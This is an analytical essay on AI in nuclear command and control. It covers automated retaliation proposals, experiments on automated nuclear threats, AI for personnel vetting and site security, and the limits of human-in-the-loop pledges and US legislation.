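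The organization wants every nuclear state to carry out a new generation of AI-informed reviews. Based on Shanahan's proposals, these could include maps of how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions, red-team tests of the systems, and disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. If such reviews could stop a purchase, they would weaken the third premise of the erosion argument, because someone would be assessing the combined effect of the small steps.

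### What would refute the argument

Each premise is at least partly empirical, so evidence could count against it.

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Insecure states accept riskier automation | Secure states automate just as much, or insecure states keep manual procedures as threats to their forces grow |
| Speed gains can be shown, safety losses cannot | Tests of learned models predict rare failures, and long records in civil aviation or similar fields confirm the predictions |
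| Small steps escape review | Reviewers block or reverse minor changes because of their combined effect |
| Safeguards that slow the system go first | Confirmation steps survive, or grow, as processing gets faster |

The second premise's statistical claim, that a short record without accidents can't rule out a small rise in *u*, is mathematical, so no evidence will refute it. The claim that learned models are hard to certify is empirical and could become outdated, for instance if defences began to stop attackers who know exactly how those defences work.

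Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the losses outweigh whatever safety AI adds. Horowitz and colleagues do not claim that they do. They think automation could reduce false alarms, accidents and unauthorized use, and that machines can do routine tasks without fatigue or distraction. Their second-strike hypothesis supports the first premise of the erosion argument, but they leave the net effect on nuclear stability open. To refute the conclusion directly, someone would have to show that a state bought AI for speed and ended up with a lower *u*, even after accounting for the checks it removed.

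## The view that surer retaliation makes nuclear forces safer

If Horowitz and colleagues are right that fear for the arsenal drives governments towards risky automation, a government that loses this fear can use slower procedures. Building on this idea, supporters of AI for surer retaliation argue that a force certain to survive an attack and receive its orders does not have to fire on an early warning. Its leaders also do not have to give subordinates launch authority in case they themselves are killed in the first minutes. On this view, spending on positive control would also improve negative control somewhat.

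### How certainty could buy restraint

The decision rule for acting on a warning shows how surer retaliation could make nuclear forces safer. A government acts when the probability of a real attack exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the harm of acting on a false alarm and *L* is the harm of waiting if the attack is real. Suppose that *C* = 9 and *L* = 10(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that the government could still retaliate after waiting. Retaliation requires that the weapons survive and that the order reaches them, so *s* is the product of those two probabilities if they are independent.

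Suppose the weapons survive with probability 0.95, but an order gets through with probability only 0.5. Then *s* is 0.475, *L* is 5.25, and the government acts on any warning it thinks more than 63 percent likely to be real. If better communications raise the probability that an order gets through to 0.95, *s* becomes 0.90 and the threshold rises to 90 percent. Better communications alone therefore let the government hold fire on some warnings that would earlier have made it launch. The government also has less reason to let submarine captains or generals fire on their own authority, which should help keep *u* low.

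A survivable force lets a government wait before retaliating, but the government may still keep the option of a quick launch. Hays describes submarines as the most survivable part of the American force, yet he also finds that American plans combine elements of launching on warning, launching after the first warheads explode, and riding out the whole attack. The United States deliberately keeps the mix ambiguous to discourage a surprise attack.

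Survivability may not last either. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, doubts that navies can keep hiding submarines hundreds of feet long, even for the next five to ten years, as AI gets better at picking faint signals out of noise. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, does not think this kind of detection is close, but says even a 10 percent rise in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, AI could lower *s* by making submarines easier to find, even as it raises *s* by improving communications.

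### What Strategic Command wants from AI

The moderate version of this view leaves the decision to fire with the president and uses AI for communications, warning and planning. US Strategic Command's testimony of March 2025, which promised to keep a human in the loop, fits this version. In the written statement, quoted by Hays, the command also said it wanted to bring AI and machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture" and needed data scientists to do so. In his spoken statement, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), General Cotton called for urgent modernization of NC3 and the nuclear forces to deter attack, reassure allies and achieve national objectives if deterrence failed. Correll, who now heads the command, wants AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's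 *Stratcom Commander*.

These aims mostly concern readiness, while Hays and Vaddi make the link to restraint more directly. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would leave time for longer conference calls with more people. Vaddi says that faster detection might give a president more time to decide whether to attack, ride out the strike or do something else.

Some possible uses of AI would help a president who waits. The United States plans to replace its most protected communications satellites by the 2030s with a design that can accommodate AI tools for managing links and spotting anomalies. After an attack, AI could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate which American forces had survived. Without such an estimate, a president might fear losing his remaining weapons if he delayed. But Hays warns that opaque algorithms or manipulated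 data could distort that estimate too.

### Where the saved minutes go

The argument about faster warning depends on who gets the time that automation saves. Hays's first-strike scenario lists the steps in order but not how long each one takes. The table uses 15 and 30 minutes, the two ends of his range, as flight times, and all its other figures are assumptions.

| Minutes | 30-minute flight, without AI | 30-minute flight, with AI | 15-minute flight, without AI | 15-minute flight, with AI |
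|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confirmation and assessment | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Conference calls and briefing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Transmission and launch | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Left for the president's decision | 9 | 14 | 3 | 7 |

Confirmation takes longest for the 30-minute flight because ground radars cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above their horizon. Software can shorten the analysis but not the wait for radar detection.

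With a 15-minute flight, AI more than doubles the president's time, from 3 minutes to 7. He could use the extra 4 minutes to check whether the radar data match the satellite data. But commanders may want the launch order 4 minutes earlier, so that more missiles leave their silos before the warheads arrive. That would lower *f* but leave the president with 3 minutes again. Budget officials may also decide that a faster system can start later, and put off replacing an early-warning radar.

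Supporters can reply that this is a policy problem that a government could deal with by setting a minimum decision time for designers and planners to respect. If a rival's faster missile uses up the minutes AI saved instead, the president still has more time than he or she would have had without AI.

The minutes available for a decision matter only to a president who wants to launch before the incoming missiles land. A president who can ride out the attack has hours or days to decide, so 4 extra minutes add little. The argument that surer retaliation makes nuclear forces safer is therefore much stronger for durable communications and survivable weapons than for faster warning.

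### An automated American response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, think the time to respond to a nuclear attack is shrinking. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), they quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile may strike 6 minutes after launch. On a 15-minute timeline, the steps before the president can start deciding take 8 minutes, even with AI. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president choose his responses in advance, and that an AI system then detect an attack, pick the response that fits it and direct the forces.

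Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives. The United States could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, put rivals under similar time pressure to push them towards arms control, or build a force able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. The last option is the clearest example of the argument that making retaliation surer ("always") helps prevent accidental or unauthorised use ("never"). Lowther and McGiffin object that it means accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the arsenal and NC3. The deaths are a weak objection to waiting, since a launch on warning would not stop the missiles already in flight, but the other two objections are more serious.

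Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on the AI system, writing that the choice among the options was not their primary concern. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) explained that they had given their earlier article a provocative title to attract readers, and that most of the interest it drew was critical.

Five years later, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) took a firmer position. It described a system with two modes, both relying on responses that the president would choose in peacetime after working through possible attacks with advisers. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorize that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode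 and tell the adversary about the switch.

Part of this proposal, having the president rehearse the decision in peacetime, needs no automation. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide and does not take part in the exercises that would prepare him. Rehearsal would help him however the warning reached him.

Automatic mode takes the decision away from the president instead of giving him more time to make it, so he loses the chance to disbelieve a false alarm. As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different designs perform each AI function, and call in a human if the algorithms disagreed. This protects against a flaw in one algorithm but not against bad data that all of them share. All of them might have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real Soviet attack. A second kind of sensor can catch such an error,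 and Lowther and McGiffin would keep the rule that requires one, but then most of the protection comes from the sensors, not from the number of algorithms.

They also compare their proposal to Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, which they think gave those leaders the confidence to ride out a first strike. The comparison does not hold for automatic mode as they describe it, because that mode responds to inbound weapons, so a president who had switched it on could no longer wait to see whether any of them exploded.

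### Do automated threats work?

Lowther and McGiffin expect automation to deter attacks because an adversary would be sure of the response. The best experimental evidence on how people react to automated nuclear threats comes from *Out of the Loop* by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), although they tested a different kind of threat. Schwartz and Horowitz asked Britons to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops, without mentioning nuclear weapons.

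The participants then read a second version, in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one treatment he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect the attack. British and American intelligence confirm that the AI system is on.

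Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024, and on 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Only the first group read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Omitting this for the later groups made the two threats more alike. Each member of the public read only one of the explicit threats, while the MPs read both, in random order.

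An explicit threat of either kind had more effect than the vague one. In the first group, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation added less, and not consistently:

| Automated compared with human-controlled threat | Estimated chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Estimated risk of a mistaken launch |
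|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | About 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 percent) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 percent) |

The MPs were thus more willing to back down from an automated threat, even though they didn't think Russia was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have thought automation would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the automated threats more credible, but the results support that only for the public and not for the MPs, whose views matter more directly to policy.

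The MP sample was small, and the 9-point result comes from reducing a seven-point scale to a yes-or-no answer. On the full scale, the difference was only 0.18 points. Everyone in the study also knew that the system existed and was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. And respondents to a questionnaire risk nothing by standing firm or backing down.

### A believable threat and a safe force

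Even a large effect would not have shown that automation makes nuclear forces safer. Suppose NATO crosses the line with probability *q*, and Russia then fires with probability *r*. If NATO holds back, Russia fires by mistake with probability *e*. The total probability of nuclear use is then *qr* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

With Putin in control, let *q* be 0.5, *r* 0.4 and *e* 0.01, which gives a total probability of nuclear use of 0.205. Now suppose that automation lowers *q* by 9 points, to 0.41, about as much as it reduced the MPs' support for crossing the line. Suppose it also raises *r* to 0.95 and *e* to 0.03. The total is then 0.41, twice as high as before. To keep it at 0.205, automation would have to cut *q* to 0.19. These numbers are invented, but they show how automation can make a threat more effective and still make nuclear use more likely. Removing the possibility that someone will decide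 not to retaliate makes the threat more believable, but it also makes retaliation more likely if the line is crossed anyway.

The result does not apply directly to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, which is meant to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. The threat of a nuclear response to such an attack is already much more credible than the threat of a nuclear strike over Estonia. Automation may therefore add less to deterrence there, while the risk of a mistaken launch remains.

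### How rivals might read it, and who needs it

A rival may see faster American planning and warning as preparation for a first strike. Vaddi gives it some reason to, since he describes threatening an adversary's nuclear forces as part of American strategy and imagines loitering conventional weapons that could destroy a mobile missile launcher sooner than a nuclear weapon could. If the tools that made American retaliation surer also made waiting more dangerous for a rival, the rival would act on less certain warnings and be more likely to fire on a false alarm.

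Supporters can reply that this depends on what the United States buys. A more durable radio link to submarines threatens a rival's missiles less than software that finds mobile launchers does. But a rival cannot easily inspect American software to check what it is for. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that explicit nuclear threats made the British public more hostile to disarmament and more willing to raise defence spending significantly. Automating the threat did not measurably increase either effect.

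The need for automation also varies by country. McGuire argues that Russia automated because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and its military is less professional. American leaders are generally confident that crews will obey, and have planned extensively for the loss of the president. He therefore thinks that removing humans from the American decision would add substantial risk for little benefit.

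This judgment rests on experience rather than measurement, but it fits the arithmetic of *u* and *f*. Replacing crews with a perfectly reliable machine would lower *f* by at most one percentage point if the crews would fail to carry out one valid order in a hundred, but by up to 20 points if they would fail to carry out one in five. Both countries would give up the same barrier against a forged order or a false one, so Russia's greater need would make automation more attractive to its leaders without making it any safer. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that obedient crews don't help if the president runs out of time to give an order. That is a serious worry for missiles in silos, but much less of one for submarines at sea, provided that someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can reach them.

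## The view that machine learning can strengthen protection against unauthorized use

Lowther, McGiffin and Strategic Command all want AI for readiness, so any gain for negative control would be a by-product. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, considers using AI for negative control directly. He thinks it could improve human control over nuclear weapons by helping to identify people whose personality or circumstances make it unwise to trust them with a weapon, and by helping to ensure that only trusted people get physical access to one.

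Lin does not favour AI everywhere in the nuclear enterprise. He considers a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

- The stakes are low, so a mistake does little harm.
- Businesses are pursuing the same application or a similar one.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against a clear ground truth.
- The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
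- Something independent of the AI can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

He adds that AI is poorly suited to subjective assessments, such as judging intent. This limitation applies to his own first example, because deciding whether an officer might misuse a weapon is partly a judgment of intent.

### Checking people with nuclear duties

The Pentagon's rules on who may work with nuclear weapons and their command systems are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). Officials evaluate these people continuously, and can disqualify them over debts, crimes, drug misuse, security violations or emotional disorders, among other things. Lin suggests that AI could sort through the large volume of information this produces. Such a system might work as follows:

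1. An agency enrols a person, using fingerprints where it needs them to match criminal records.
2. Software searches police, court and financial records, and estimates whether each new entry belongs to that person or to someone with a similar name.
3. A model flags entries that may matter, such as an arrest or a sudden large debt.
4. An analyst confirms the entry and asks for an explanation.
5. A commander decides whether the person keeps nuclear duties.

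Much of this already exists for security clearances in general. Defense One (2025) reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in "continuous vetting", which reviews their records automatically. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA stopped requesting periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. The automated checks are therefore replacing an older safeguard as well as adding a new one. Machine learning is a more recent addition. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. Lin presents the version for nuclear duties only as a possibility.

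Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report on nuclear facilities, distinguish sharply between flagging a specific problem in someone's records and scoring the person's overall trustworthiness. An analyst can verify that a court convicted someone but has no correct trustworthiness score to check a result against. They warn that data on real insiders may be too scarce for such scores ever to perform well.

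The Pentagon has explored tools that estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. A defence official said researchers had trained the models mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies, who have much less to lose than a real spy. According to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now says that its polygraph research uses no language models, facial analysis or vocal analysis. The agency did not address other models that look for deceptive patterns of speech.

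### Recognizing people at the door

To enrol a person, a biometric lock uses a sensor to record their face, fingerprint or way of walking, and stores the recording as a list of numbers. When someone later tries to enter, the lock makes a new list and opens if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold. Raising the threshold locks out fewer authorized people but admits more impostors.

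Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 100 chance of holding a working access card and a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a face check. Requiring both reduces the chance of entry to 1 in 100,000, if the two are independent. If the card fails for 1 percent of genuine staff and the face check for 2 percent, about 3 percent can't get in. The site therefore needs a backup, such as a guard who inspects documents. But if the guard would let 1 impostor in 100 through, impostors will go to the guard, and the face check adds almost no protection.

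Baweja and colleagues note that face recognition systems for access control are already on sale and that research in the field is active. They stress that these systems often act with little human intervention, need a robust backup and may work less well for some demographic groups. Lin gives the example of gait recognition, where a person's walk is harder to steal than a card but a sprained ankle could lock out an authorized user.

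### Watching storage sites

Conventional perimeter sensors react to wind, animals and rain as well as to intruders. Russell and Stern, in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, write that frequent nuisance alarms make guards complacent. Their method, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, links reports from several sensors, such as radar and video, into tracks. It suppresses tracks that look like weather or moving foliage and raises an alarm for tracks that show deliberate movement. It also decides case by case whether one sensor's report is enough or two must agree, which is the choice between "either enough" and "both required" in the earlier arithmetic.

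Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, reports that the system detected 35 out of 35 people walking, and did equally well with people running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their bellies. These results support a detection rate of at least 92 percent for each type of movement, with 95 percent confidence. The nuisance-alarm figures for this test came from a 28-hour period, which is too short to cover a range of weather.

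In a separate series of 95 drone flights, Russell's team combined ordinary radars with a radio receiver. One radar alone had detected 54 percent of drones and produced 509 nuisance alarms a day. With the receiver and the algorithm, it detected 67 percent and produced 4 a day. The combination reduced both missed detections and nuisance alarms, although it still missed a third of the drones.

Another system, Scylla, analyses existing camera feeds to find intruders, weapons and unusual behaviour. Shinego (2024), in *Defense Department tests AI software, advances to improve physical security posture*, describes a test at the Blue Grass Army Depot, a munitions site in Kentucky, where the software spotted an armed person climbing a water tower a mile away. The Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters thought the software's most important use could be protecting the strategic arsenal. Duncan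 (2025), in *AI-PROPELLED SECURITY*, reports an accuracy above 96 percent but says the work is still in the research phase. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many of the alerts would be real.

### Looking for intruders on command networks

Software that detects abnormal network activity learns which machines normally communicate, at what times and with how much data. It then scores new traffic by how far it departs from that pattern and alerts an analyst to large departures. For example, if a maintenance laptop that has only contacted two machines contacts a third at 3 a.m., the analyst can ask its owner why.

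Baweja and colleagues mention commercial products that already do this. The NC3 cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mentioned to War on the Rocks still seems to be in development.

Command networks pose a particular difficulty because their traffic changes in a crisis. If Steinbruner is right that many of the changes during an alert happen locally and unpredictably, a model trained on peacetime traffic may produce a flood of false alarms just as analysts become busiest. Training it on exercises would help somewhat. An intruder who is already on the network during training may also become part of what the model treats as normal. (Whether such an intruder could cause a launch is a separate matter.)

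### What Lin's criteria imply

None of the four uses has low stakes, and businesses are pursuing all of them or something similar. Lin's other criteria separate them more clearly:

| Use | Time for review | Clear ground truth | Works without the AI | Failure can be limited | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | Days | For the record, but not for intent | Yes, if people keep reporting problems | Yes, if a commander decides | Automated checks fielded for clearances, machine learning being added |
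| Biometric entry | Seconds | Yes | Only with a strict backup | Yes, if more barriers lie inside | Face recognition on sale, gait proposed |
| Site monitoring | Seconds to minutes | Yes, from staged intrusions | Only if other sensors and guards remain | Yes, if locks and barriers delay intruders | Tested |
| Network monitoring | Varies | Partly, from staged attacks | Yes, if it only listens | Yes, if an analyst approves any block | On sale, NC3 version in development |

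All four compare well with automated checks on a launch order, which would leave very little time for review. But most of their benefits depend on whether other protections stay in place. Russell estimates that a perimeter using the Sandia system could cost 40 percent less than a traditional one, partly because it would need no lights for detection and no trenches for power cables. A site can use a better sensor to improve protection or to maintain it for less money, just as planners can use minutes saved by AI for deliberation or for an earlier launch.

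For *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) consulted 15 experts from American national laboratories. Most chose physical monitoring as a priority, and about as many chose cyber security. Many also gave high priority to insider threats. They noted that current methods rely mostly on badge records and camera footage, and that the 2014 sabotage of Belgium's Doel-4 reactor had shown the limits of both.

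### One threat among 10,000 people

Insider threats are statistically the hardest case because they are so rare. Suppose that one of 10,000 cleared people is a real threat, and that a detector catches 95 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people and at most one real threat, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags will be correct.

Suppose that human reviewers clear 95 percent of the innocent people they examine and flag 90 percent of the threats, and that any second test is independent of the first and has the same error rates.

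| Procedure | Chance of catching the threat | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Detector, then human review | 85.5% | 5 | 15% |
| Two independent detectors | 90% | 1 | 47% |
| Two detectors, then human review | 81% | 0.05 | 94% |

Each extra step removes most of the false alarms but also misses some real threats. The second test helps much less if it uses the same information as the first. If half of the innocent people flagged by the first test also fail the second, perhaps because both tests flag the same old debt, 50 innocent people remain and fewer than 2 percent of those still flagged are real threats.

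Even the single detector is useful, though, because it narrows the search from 10,000 people to about 101. A flagged person is about 94 times more likely to be a threat than someone picked at random. A security office could investigate 101 people, but dismissing them all would do great harm.

The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on how often the test runs. If it runs monthly and its errors are independent each time, it will wrongly flag about 1,100 of the 10,000 people at least once in a year. If the errors come from permanent features of people's records, it will keep flagging the same 100.

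High accuracy does not solve the problem, because software that declared all 10,000 people harmless would be 99.99 percent accurate and catch nobody. It is also unclear how anyone could establish the 95 percent catch rate. Testers would need to try the detector on about 60 known insiders, with no misses, to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. Baweja and colleagues conclude that AI should not be used to predict insider threats, only to inform the professionals who make the judgment.

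Screening could still lower *u* considerably because of the two-person rule. If 1 person in 10,000 is a threat and crews form at random, about 1 pair in 100 million will consist of two threats. Screening that removed 81 percent of threats would make such pairs about 28 times rarer. But two people who plan to act together will try to serve together, and both may be of a type the detector misses.

### Lockouts, attacks and inattention

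A wrongful suspension adds to *f* if it leaves nobody to carry out an order. If commanders suspended everyone the single detector flagged, about 2 percent of two-person crews would lose at least one member. Spare crews could cover that, but a software fault could affect many people at once. In January 2026 a software release made DCSA records wrongly show that people were no longer in continuous vetting. Jamison also reports a complaint that unresolved alerts had kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts.

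Commanders can avoid most of this by treating a flag as a reason to investigate someone rather than suspend them. The drawback is that someone who poses a real threat stays on duty during the investigation, with the two-person rule and the locks as protection. Military planners can also keep biometric checks at storage sites, where a delay usually does little harm, and leave them out of the final steps before a launch.

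Attackers may also target the detector. The damage they can do depends on whether it can suppress alarms or only add them. If a camera system only adds alarms to those from an existing fence sensor, an intruder who fools it still has to get past the fence sensor. The Sandia algorithm suppresses alarms to reduce nuisance alerts, so an intruder who learned to move like windblown foliage might prevent an alarm that the sensor would otherwise have raised. According to Russell's briefing, a vulnerability assessment was scheduled for completion in June 2026. In *Topical Report for DMA*, also from Sandia, Steven Horowitz (2026) considers an attacker who destroys the sensor. Its loss could serve as an alarm, but guards would then need another way to see where the attack was coming from.

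The data need protection too. A file showing which missile officers are in debt would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach.

Guards may stop watching once software does it for them. Duncan presents this partly as an advantage, because guards can leave the control room for checkpoints and other places at risk. Suppose that guards watching screens catch 60 percent of intruders and the software catches 96 percent. If their errors are independent, together they catch 98.4 percent. If the guards stop watching, the software alone still catches 96 percent, more than the guards did before it was installed. But suppose the software catches only 20 percent of intruders who use an unfamiliar disguise, while guards would still catch 60 percent. Together they would catch 68 percent of these intruders, but if the guards stopped watching, the share caught would fall to 20 percent,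 from 60 percent before the software was installed.

Baweja and colleagues recommend keeping traditional monitoring and holding regular exercises so that people keep the skill. Fewer nuisance alarms should also help guards take the remaining ones seriously, as Russell and Stern argue.

### Will people still report problems?

The reliability programme depends on people reporting concerns about themselves and others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* lists commanders, supervisors, medical staff, peers and the individuals themselves among those involved in monitoring. If they expect software to count every disclosure against someone, they may stay silent.

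Suppose people report 60 percent of serious problems and software finds half of the rest, bringing the total to 80 percent. If surveillance cuts reporting to 30 percent, the total falls to 65 percent, still slightly above the 60 percent found without software. The software would do more harm than good only if reporting fell below 20 percent. The US government's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* includes a useful measure, the share of continuous-vetting alerts that officials had not already learned about from the person or a third party. Official vetting figures need caution, however, because the Government Accountability Office reviewed clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and rated only 14 percent of the continuous-vetting data accurate and complete.

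People's fear that seeking mental health care will endanger their clearance may be exaggerated. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, calls this belief a "pervasive myth". But people who believe it can stay silent just as they would if the penalty were real, and nuclear duties have stricter requirements than an ordinary clearance.

A court or credit record usually appears after something has gone wrong, whereas a friend may notice trouble weeks earlier. If software discourages people from reporting problems, it could therefore leave a troubled officer on duty for longer, even if it finds as many problems as those people would have reported.

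## The view that a human in the loop is enough

Lin's suggestions for personnel checks and site security leave the final decision to a person. The nuclear-armed governments that have spoken about AI mostly apply the same idea to the weapons themselves, accepting that AI may inform and speed up nuclear operations as long as people decide whether to fire.

Requiring a human in the loop forbids letting a machine start a nuclear war on its own, and states with very different command systems can all accept the rule. A person may also have information that the sensors do not provide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that only someone who could look beyond the sensor data could have told the 1979 training tape from a real attack. Lin also thinks that wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in the decision whether to use nuclear weapons.

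A person can be involved at many points between the warning of an attack and the use of a nuclear weapon, and governments have not all promised to keep one at the same points.

### What governments have promised

The Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Hays quotes the same sentence from General Cotton's statement of March 2025, so the commitment was still in place after a change of president.

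In a 2022 United Nations working paper, Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. Britain separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

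The US State Department then drafted similar language for its Political Declaration on military AI, which it invited other countries to endorse. According to Shanahan, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the Chinese account, stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their agreement is not binding. Shanahan describes the wider international consensus as agreement "in principle rather than in practice", and adds that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan did not address further talks with China on the subject.

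Lin lists commitments by these four countries and none by Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. The list may be incomplete, but it is consistent with the 2025 workshop summary, according to which four of the five major nuclear powers had made such statements.

### From a pledge to a law

The United States has also put a policy on AI in nuclear command into law, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) records that the House passed the compromise bill on 11 December 2024, and President Biden signed it later that month. Encode calls section 1638 the first US policy on the subject, which is true only if "policy" means legislation, because the Nuclear Posture Review had addressed the subject two years earlier.

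The section has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and creates no duty. In it, the U.S. Congress sees opportunities to use AI in making strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, planning more efficiently and modeling how weapons work. It also urges care to ensure that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

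The second part states a policy that the use of AI should leave "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" intact. It names three things to protect: the way weapons systems function, the validation of messages from those in command, and the principle of positive human actions. But Congress did not define "safeguards", require any test or report, or name a penalty. An official could use section 1638 to identify the right questions about whether a piece of software is acceptable, but the section gives no procedure for answering them.

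Congress passed another defence act a year later. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* does not mention AI in its overview of the act's notable nuclear provisions, though it may leave out minor ones.

A firmer rule is now before Congress. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought this ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier.

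The bill has moved slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. On 14 July, a procedural vote to take it up failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, amid disputes over military spending and Iran.

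### Human control and negative control

All these texts would rule out a machine that decided by itself to start a nuclear war. They offer much less protection against other kinds of wrongful use. A foreign intruder who forged a launch order, or a rogue officer who fired without one, would not violate a pledge that humans, instead of AI, must control the decision, because both are human. Negative control requires that the weapon stay unused until the *right* human has decided to use it.

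| Text | Steps it covers | Protection against unauthorized use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing, deciding and executing | Indirect, by keeping people in the execution of orders |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Informing, deciding and executing | Indirect, as above |
| British pledge, 2022 | Political control at all times | Depends on how Britain interprets "control" |
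| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | Deciding | Only against a launch that a machine decides on |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Executing, validating orders and maintaining safeguards | Direct |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | Deciding on a launch or detonation | Only against a launch that a machine decides on |

Suppose the Pentagon bought AI software to authenticate launch orders faster, and the software accepted one forged order in a thousand where the old equipment had accepted one in a million. The president would still make every real decision, so the purchase would be consistent with the Biden–Xi understanding. But it would make this barrier a thousand times weaker and raise *u*. Of the six texts, only Section 1638 clearly addresses this problem, because it lists the validation of communications.

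None of the six commitments limits *f*, the risk that a valid order fails. Sound validation and the opportunities that Congress lists would also help readiness, but a country could keep all six and still have a command system that often failed to deliver valid orders.

A pledge to keep a human in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons therefore does little to settle whether AI weakens safeguards. It leaves open what happens to locks, codes and authentication, and how a leader reaches that decision.

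### A chain with one person at the end

Lin's main objection to the pledges concerns this second gap. He imagines a fully automated system that processes satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way, and gives the national leader a single high-confidence recommendation, which the leader approves. The system technically satisfies the pledges because a human was in the loop and kept political control, but the leader had only the information the system supplied.

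The objection is strongest against the Biden–Xi understanding and the Senate committee's draft, which cover only the decision to launch. It is less clear that the system would satisfy the American promise of 2022. Deciding whether missiles are on their way is surely "critical to informing" the president, and on a strict reading a person would also have to take part in that step. Lin answers that nobody has settled how far "the loop" extends. It plainly includes the decision to launch, but may or may not include assessing warnings or recommending targets.

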